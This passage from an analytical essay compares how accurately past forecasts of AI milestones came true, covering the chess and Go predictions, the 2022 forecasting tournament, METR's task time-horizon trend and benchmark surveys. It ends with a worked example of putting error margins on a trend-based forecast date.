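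To compare misses in both directions, we invert every ratio below 1, so a ratio of 0.5 becomes a factor of 2. The next table groups the forecasts in three ways and gives the median factor for each group, excluding the disputed StarCraft forecast.

| Group | Too early | Too late | About right or disputed | Median factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware extrapolation | 1 | 1 | 0 | Only two: 1.1 and 3.5 |
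| Rating-curve fits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Expert judgement | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Practitioner and player surveys | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Betting | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Made before 1980 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Made in the 1980s | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Made in the 1990s | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Made in 2000 or later | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Chess | 11 | 9 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Go | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |

The game made almost no difference to the typical error, although the Go forecasts varied more in accuracy. Half of the Go forecasts were within a factor of 1.3, and three were off by a factor of five or more. The era made little consistent difference to the size of the errors.

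The method seems to matter more than the era or the game. All three curve fits were accurate to within a factor of 1.4, but only a third of the expert judgements were. Three judgements picked at random would all do that well about one time in 27. However, three curve fits is a very small sample, and the 1.4 threshold was chosen after seeing the results.

Forecasts that looked further ahead also missed by more years, but by a similar factor. The median miss was 2 years for the ten forecasts that looked six years ahead or less, and 8.5 years for the 18 that looked at least ten years ahead. The median factors were 1.5 and 1.7.

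### Changing only the method

The closest matches are the chess forecasts of 1986–1990, when Deep Blue's win was seven to eleven years away.

| Forecast | Method | Date | Miss in years | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Curve | 1998 | 1, too late | 1.1 |
| Levy, 1986 | Curve | 1994 | 3, too early | 1.4 |
| Survey median, 1989 | Survey | 2000 | 3, too late | 1.4 |
| Adams, 1990 | Judgement | 1994 | 3, too early | 1.8 |
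| Deep Thought team, 1990 | Hardware | 1992 | 5, too early | 3.5 |
| Survey mean, 1989 | Survey | 2005 | 8, too late | 2.0 |
| Levy, 1989 | Judgement | 2014 | 17, too late | 3.1 |

The hardware forecast had a smaller error in years than both the survey mean and Levy's guess, but it had the largest error as a ratio between predicted and actual waits, because the team expected to wait only two years. Levy's curve and the survey median tie on both measures. The curve implied a wait of 8 years when the actual wait was 11, and the survey median implied 11 years when the actual wait was 8.

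A different scoring rule breaks that tie. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast wait on either side of the forecast date, which means a waiting-time ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. The survey median passes at 0.73, and Levy's curve fails at 1.38. A forecast wait can be up to 1.43 times too long but only 1.3 times too short and still pass, so the rule slightly favors pessimists.

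Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, recommends comparing forecasts with a naive baseline, since otherwise we can't tell how hard the questions were. One such baseline, always predicting "ten years", would have missed by a factor of 1.1 in 1986, 1.3 in 1989 and 1.4 in 1990. Of the forecasts in the table, only Kurzweil's was more accurate than this baseline applied in the same year. The baseline did well only because of when these forecasts happened to be made; it would have failed badly in 1958 or 1996. The survey and Levy's curve may have benefited from the same lucky timing.

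Levy made one forecast from a graph and another by guessing, and the graph came much closer. This fits the advice in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) to ask experts to build a simple model and then use the model instead of their opinion.

Feng-hsiung Hsu is a counterexample. In the 1989 survey he predicted 1994, but a year later his team predicted 1992 based on hardware. Between the two forecasts, according to Hsu and colleagues, Kasparov easily beat a six-processor version of Deep Thought in two exhibition games. The later forecast was more detailed but less accurate, although 1992 was only the earliest date the team thought possible.

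Levy (1997) later compared methods himself in an *ICCA Journal* article subtitled "The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess". He reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had been nearly right and by what margin, then compared these educated guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and the other from playing strength gained per year.

Levy wanted to judge whether Deep Blue was really stronger than Kasparov, which six games could not settle. He concluded that it was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Using a trend this way is sensible, but if the extrapolations help decide how strong Deep Blue was, its strength can't also be independent evidence that they were right. Levy's conclusion also leaves open whether a program had overtaken the champion by 1997. If that happened a year or so later, Kurzweil's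 forecast was exact and Levy's own curve was further off.

Go allows two more matched comparisons, between Hut and the Foresight Exchange in 1997 and between Bostrom and Yamashita in the 2010s. In both cases the less accurate forecast was one person's judgement. But Hut was not a Go programmer and Yamashita was, so the forecasters differed in knowledge as well as method.

### Changing only the person or the game

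Differences between forecasts made with the same method at the same time were often larger than differences between methods. In one week of March 1993, seven people in the discussion of Phelps and Whitley predicted when a program would defeat the world chess champion. Their answers ranged from early 1994 to 2020, and one was "never", though not all of them specified a match.

Their median is 2008, which is 11 years too late and implies a wait almost four times as long as the actual one. The experts surveyed in 1989 had a median of about 2000, so the later group was much less accurate despite being four years closer to the event. However, the two groups consisted mostly of different people, and seven answers is a small sample. Asking only one expert could have made expert judgement look excellent or useless, since Paul Hsieh said 1996, one year early, and Don Wedding said 2020, 23 years late.

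In the 1990 panel, the same three people used the same procedure for every game, so only the game varied. Three of their four misses were in small-board Go, Chinese chess and bridge. Ten years later, a panel that shared one member with the first was again probably too optimistic about small-board Go and Chinese chess.

So the game does matter, but it is more useful to ask how close programs already are to the best humans and whether known techniques can close the gap. Armstrong and colleagues make a related distinction between "grind", which is progress that hard work and resources can be expected to deliver, and "insight", which needs an unexpected new idea and is much harder to predict the timing of. By this account, chess in 1990 mostly needed grind, while Go in 1997 needed at least one insight.

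This distinction is easier to apply in hindsight. In 1981 Ken Thompson thought that chess, too, might need something beyond faster search. In 2007 critics of Hsu's plan for Go thought brute force could never work, and they were largely right about the technique but wrong about the date. If a forecaster thinks a game requires insight, that is a reason to give a wider range of dates, but not necessarily later dates.

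### Did forecasters go from too early to too late?

Expert forecasts appear to have shifted over time from too early to too late. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted a quarter of the actual wait. The most common guess in 1981 was close to right, and Hut in 1997 and Bostrom in 2014 predicted about five times the actual wait.

Of the eight judgement forecasts in the table made by 1981, five were too early. Of the seven made from 1988 onwards, one was too early, five were too late and one was right. If the date of a forecast made no difference, a shift at least this large would occur about one time in eight. The evidence for a shift is weaker than this probability implies, because five of the earlier forecasts came from a single tournament.

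The clearest explanation is that people give similar answers regardless of how close the event is. Six of the forecasts in the table named a date ten years ahead:

- For chess, the waiting-time ratio was 3.9 in 1958, 2.1 in 1968 and 1.6 in 1981.
- For Go, it was 0.9 in 2007, 0.2 in 2014 and 0.07 in 2015.

These six forecasts came from three expert judgements, a bet, a hardware extrapolation and a poll. All six predicted a wait of ten years, so the ratio depended only on the actual wait. Someone who predicts ten years every year will give a date that is too early at first and too late near the end, without becoming more pessimistic.

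Predictions of human-level AI show a similar pattern. Armstrong and colleagues examined a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. More than a third of these placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. This was true for experts, non-experts and predictions whose dates had already passed. The predictions did not converge over time. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

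These figures measure disagreement rather than accuracy, because most of the forecast dates had not yet passed when the study appeared. Chess does seem to have been easier to forecast, since the expected wait shrank between 1981 and 1989, as it should if people have a particular date in mind.

The direction of the errors also depends on who was willing to name a date. Into the 1970s, most top chess players thought programs would not soon play even at master level, which the machine Belle reached in 1983. Few of these players gave a year, so they don't appear in the table. The early rows come mainly from people confident enough to make a definite prediction or bet on it, which makes the period look more optimistic than it was.

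Method explains the direction of the errors no better than era does. The chess forecasts of 1986–1990 include one curve that was too early and one that was too late, and the expert judgements also erred in both directions. Only betting leaned strongly one way, with four of its six forecasts too early and one too late. But Levy won two of those four bets by looking for people he thought were too optimistic.

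### Comparisons across other technologies

Because there are so few game forecasts, larger studies of technology forecasting are a useful check. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast, including its method. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. As in the game record, forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

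They also assessed separately whether an event happened and when, which a single forecast date combines. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the timing.

According to Mullins, that research began with an analysis of about 300 forecasts. New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up from 2012. Analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055. Numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods did significantly better than random guessing, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

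For the 2018 study, Mullins examined forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to space travel. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and chose the documents, which contained 435 forecasts that the researchers could verify. The table shows the five methods with enough forecasts to compare. The average miss covers only events that had happened and leaves out a few extreme errors.

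| Method | Forecasts verified | Successful under the 30% rule | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Quantitative trends clearly beat expert sourcing. Their lead over models and qualitative trends was small enough to be chance.

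Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, the oldest document in the study. The apparent advantage of trend forecasts over expert forecasts could therefore be due to weak expert judgement, the difficulty of forecasting in 1964, or the particular experts RAND asked. The trend forecasts came from only three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so documents that used the same method differed more than most of the methods did.

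The questions differed too. Muehlhauser lists some of the forecasts from the 1964 report, including general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Half of the quantitative forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Population changes slowly and governments count it regularly, so an expert asked about it might have done as well as the trend.

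The study's results also differ from those of Fye and colleagues in two ways. Among these long-range forecasts, only about a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, compared with two thirds for quantitative trends, so experts were not better at predicting whether an event would happen. Success rates were also similar at every time horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11–20 years and 36% beyond that. This similarity is partly due to the scoring, because the 30% rule allows an error of 3 years on a ten-year forecast and 9 years on a thirty-year one.

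Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which should succeed 21% of the time. This doesn't follow for expert sourcing, because the experts' success rate was below 21%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Muehlhauser, who oversaw the project at Open Philanthropy, did not find the project's model of random guessing convincing.

The evidence that accuracy depends on the subject is somewhat clearer. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. Fewer than half of the forecasts were judged good and timely, but in computing and communication about 80% were correct. All the forecasts came from the same book, so neither the forecasters nor the era can explain the difference. Fye and colleagues also found better results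 for computers and robots than for other technologies, but could not explain why. Differences between fields therefore seem larger than the difference between chess and Go.

A survey's forecast also depends on who responds. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave significantly earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of the two general conferences. The paper also summarizes an earlier survey by Toby Walsh, in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for human-level AI, while readers of an article about the poker program Libratus gave 2039. The choice of respondents can therefore move a survey's date by about 25 years, which is more than the gap between any two methods in the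 chess comparison.

### Problems with the game record

The 31 forecasts are much less independent than they look, because fifteen are about the same event, a program beating the world chess champion. Almost all the matched comparisons for chess depend on the date of that event. Deep Blue and Kasparov were level before the last game of their 1997 match. If Kasparov had won that game and IBM had stopped there, the milestone might have come as late as 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, since the matches that champions played against programs in 2002 and 2003 all ended in draws.

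If 2006 is used as the outcome, the ranking of the chess forecasts almost reverses. The survey mean is then the most accurate, off by a factor of 1.1. Levy's guess and the survey median are both off by about 1.5, Kurzweil's curve by 2.0, Levy's curve by 2.5 and the hardware forecast by 8. The hardware forecast has the largest error factor with either outcome date. A different result in one game of chess could therefore have made expert opinion look more accurate than trend-fitting.

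Forecasts that people had a reason to repeat are also overrepresented in the record. Simon and Newell's is famous because it failed, and Kurzweil's because it nearly succeeded. Nobody has searched systematically for every curve fitted to chess ratings, so some forgotten ones may have predicted 1985 or 2020. This is a bigger problem for the curve fits than for the 1989 survey, whose organizers published many people's answers together before anyone knew the result.

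Milestones that programs have not reached bias the table in the other direction. A forecast gets a signed error only after its event has happened, so the forecasts that were too early by the most are missing. The average misses in Mullins's study have the same bias. The experts' successful and late predictions averaged about six years too late, but this average excludes the two thirds of their predictions that had not come true.

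Some forecasters were building the machine themselves. The hardware forecast of 1990 was partly a project plan, and most of its error came from the schedule. According to Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, the new chip's design was in full swing only from 1992, the year the finished machine was supposed to play its first game. Hsu had designed Deep Thought's simpler move-generator chip in about six months, but the new chip took more than three years. Armstrong and colleagues note that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. An outsider using the same hardware figures might have allowed more time.

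Builders were sometimes too pessimistic, however. Thompson and Hyatt both predicted dates that were much too late, perhaps because they knew their programs' weaknesses so well.

Finally, the newer games have too few forecasts to test the effects of method and game separately. The table has one dated forecast for poker and two for StarCraft, all from surveys or expert judgement, and none for checkers or Dota 2. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that OpenAI would beat a professional Dota 2 team, not for a date.

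These gaps are systematic because people fitted curves only to games with steady, measurable progress, which makes a game easier to forecast by any method. As a result, nobody tested curve fitting on a game like StarCraft, where it would probably have been least accurate.

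## Choosing a method for forecasting AI: later tests

Since 2022, researchers have scored how well trends, surveys and expert judgement predicted AI milestones outside games. The best of these tests avoid two weaknesses of the record of game forecasts, because many forecasters answered the same questions at the same time and the organizers kept every answer, not only the memorable ones.

### The 2022 tournament

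From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in these subjects. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts again. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy.

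By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concludes that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities the groups assigned to four outcomes, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
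|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 for the Olympiad, so the experts were closer but still badly wrong. The four outcomes are not independent tests, because they all resulted from the same general improvement in language models.

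The experts did better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in general. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median may have beaten the first rule, but it did not beat the second.

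This supports the finding from games that trends are hard to beat. But many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, and both rules do well on those, so the overall result doesn't show that extending a trend would have beaten the panel on AI. Pooling couldn't correct the AI forecasts, because both groups had made the same mistake.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that showed the same bias. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the actual scores fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts.

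### A trend in the length of tasks

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

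METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α is higher for stronger AIs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the horizon for 80% success about two doublings below the one for 50%. With that gap, the formula reduces to roughly

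p = h / (h + t),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days) since 2019, and noted a possible speed-up since 2024. We can check that trend against later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, an increase of 3.6 doublings. The trend implied that this increase would take 25 months, but it took just over 11, a waiting-time ratio of 0.46.

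The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the true figure were 5.3 hours, the ratio would be only 0.7, so the long-run trend was probably too slow.

Judgement was not a reliable way to correct the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. That made the faster scenario too high by a factor of 3.5, though a model passed eight hours only six months later. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives just over an hour and a half, which was too low by a factor of 1.4.

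The forecast depends heavily on which years go into the fit, as it did for the Go program Zen. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table applies METR's three doubling times starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a time horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
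|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 122 hours |

The February estimate of 12 hours was higher than all three forecasts and closest to the one based on the most recent years. In Go, the forecast based on the most recent years had been the worst.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. A month later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this forecast looked much too low. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure a horizon that long.

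Measurement had become a serious problem. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the results were consistent with the trend.

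In November, METR released a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

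The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 131 days, an error that large would shift a forecast date by about five months.

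### Trends in benchmark scores

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether a forecaster could have chosen the right curve in advance. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and measured how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. It then added one observation and repeated the test. For METR's horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024.

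On three of four measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Two lines predicted best, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

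This looks similar to the change in Go after Monte Carlo tree search. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the second line, because there were no reasoning models to fit it to. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. The measures that sped up mostly tested mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on them.

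### A survey of forecasts for 2025

In a survey, the AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, to make one-year forecasts of AI results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
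| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

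These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the 2022 panel. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three, and people who sign up for such a survey are likely to follow AI closely. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch AI's reviewer read the reasons a few dozen people gave and suspected that some had not extended the benchmark's existing trend.

Extending a trend would have improved the revenue forecast only slightly. Some respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. From a corrected base of $6.4 billion, tripling gives $19.2 billion, which is slightly better than the median forecast but still far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

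The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in three areas. The median forecast probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three increases happened, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. The survey's forecasts were therefore most accurate on questions with past numerical data, although these questions were also easier to define.

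### AI forecasters

Forecasters can now also ask an AI for predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's continually updated forecasting test.

This came sooner than the superforecasters expected. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. That figure comes from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which disputes the institute's summary of the findings. The forecast may still prove right, because AI has matched the score but not beaten it.

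AI can also improve a forecast without being the best forecaster. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using market prices alone. The system's forecasts evidently reflected some information that traders had missed, or their errors differed from the market's.

None of this shows whether AI can predict when a milestone ten years away will be reached. Contests use questions that resolve soon, and ForecastBench includes some on the Elo ratings of professional chess players, which rarely change much in a few weeks. Language models have not existed long enough for anyone to score their ten-year forecasts. Testing them on old questions doesn't work well, because a model asked to forecast as if it were 1990 was trained on text reporting that Deep Blue won in 1997.

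Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so it could not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

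### Which method for which question

When programs' performance has been measured over time and is already close to the human level, the first method to try is a straight line fitted to a long period of data. In 1990, such a line put the chess milestone between 1996 and 1998. Forecasters should fit the line to several periods and report all the resulting dates. They should also check that the test can still measure stronger systems, since METR's tasks became too easy just as its trend was attracting the most attention.

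When no curve exists, the median of many people's forecasts is a safer choice than one person's forecast. Robert Hyatt's later forecast for chess and Piet Hut's for Go were both far off, although both men were well informed. But even a large group can share an error, as happened with the Olympiad. It is often worth looking for a partial curve as well, such as the growing size of the poker games that researchers could solve.

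If a change of technique is plausible, a forecaster can make one forecast in which it happens and another in which it doesn't, and give each a probability. In 2015, a Go forecaster could have combined a forecast based on Zen's slow recent progress with a faster one based on the new neural-network results. The faster forecast should not replace the slower one entirely. Reasoning models did speed up the trend in time horizons, but someone who had counted on an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 would still have been too early.

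A vague milestone needs a better definition before any method can help. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra decided that this forecast had failed when AI began proving many theorems, but then found the case more ambiguous. The AI Digest survey lost a question because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks. For a time horizon, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date about 14 months later at the original seven-month doubling time. A forecaster should therefore specify the test, the success rate and who will judge the result.

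### Adding a margin of error to a trend date

The record of game forecasts can supply the margin of error. Suppose someone in February 2026 wanted to forecast when an AI would reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, counts that as a month of skilled work. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would take 498 days, until June 2027.

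The next step is to multiply the wait by the waiting-time ratios of past forecasts. The dated game forecasts provide 30 ratios if we leave out the disputed one for StarCraft and use the midpoint of each range. Their median is 1.0, so this step doesn't change the central date.

| Past forecasts included | Ratios | Actual wait | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 16 of 30 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 354 to 797 days | January 2027 to April 2028 |
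| Middle 24 of 30 | 0.2 to 2.1 | 95 to 1,046 days | May 2026 to December 2028 |

The forecast is then June 2027, with about an even chance that the milestone falls between January 2027 and April 2028. The end of 2026 is 329 days after the starting point, or 0.66 of the forecast wait. Seven of the 30 ratios are below 0.66, so the chance of reaching the milestone by that date is 23%.

The forecast should change as time passes. By early December 2026, 0.61 of the forecast wait will have gone by. If a reliable test then showed that no model had reached 167 hours, the seven ratios below 0.61 would no longer be possible. The median of the other 23 is 1.25, which would move the central date to October 2027.

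This range is wide for good reason. *The Customer Is the Builder* instead calculates uncertainty bands for its forecast dates by repeatedly resampling the AI models used in the fit. Those bands don't account for uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks or for a possible change in the trend itself.

Using only the three curve fits from games would give a much narrower range of ratios, from 0.9 to 1.4, but METR's own trend has already missed by more than that, with a ratio of 0.46. That ratio falls within the middle 24 of the full set. Half of the ratios in the full set depend on the date of Deep Blue's win, and the set mixes good methods with bad ones, so it is best used as a rough guide to how wrong such forecasts tend to be.

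### Can anyone rate general AI?

One objection is that chess forecasters had ratings for both the programs and the champion, whereas general AI has no agreed scale and no single opponent whose level marks the goal.

Time horizons are a partial answer, because they measure very different tasks in the same unit. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index is broader but harder to interpret, because the number doesn't correspond to anything a human does.

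METR's scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, so the uneven scale may explain part of the apparent speed-up in that period, but it can't explain the rise from one hour to twelve.

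Time horizon may stop being a meaningful unit for very long tasks. Cotra pointed out that a one-hour task is hard to divide, while people usually split a year-long project into parts. If AI agents can also split up projects, a system that reliably handles two weeks of work might manage much larger ones, and its measured horizon could rise very suddenly.

The larger problem is the gap between tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons at 80% success with data on real work at OpenAI and Google, and found that the horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. If that gap stayed the same, real work would lag the trend by about five doublings, or nearly two years at 131 days per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

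METR's new tasks also showed weaknesses in AI models' judgement. Newsroom America reports that the models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. A forecaster who extends the trend for coding tasks to all research work assumes that such judgement will improve at a similar rate.

AI development also differs from the games because AI systems now help build their successors, whereas chess programs did not make their programmers faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's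 own contribution probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If it is right, extending past progress in a straight line will give dates that are too late.

The best reply to the objection is to forecast general AI in two steps. A forecaster can use a trend to estimate when AI will reach a measurable ability, such as completing month-long software tasks, and then give a separate probability that this ability is enough for the larger goal. Cotra's forecasts have this form. The time horizon came mainly from a trend, while the 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 was a judgement about what else such research requires. This lets others check the forecast of the measurable ability long before anyone can tell whether that ability is enough.
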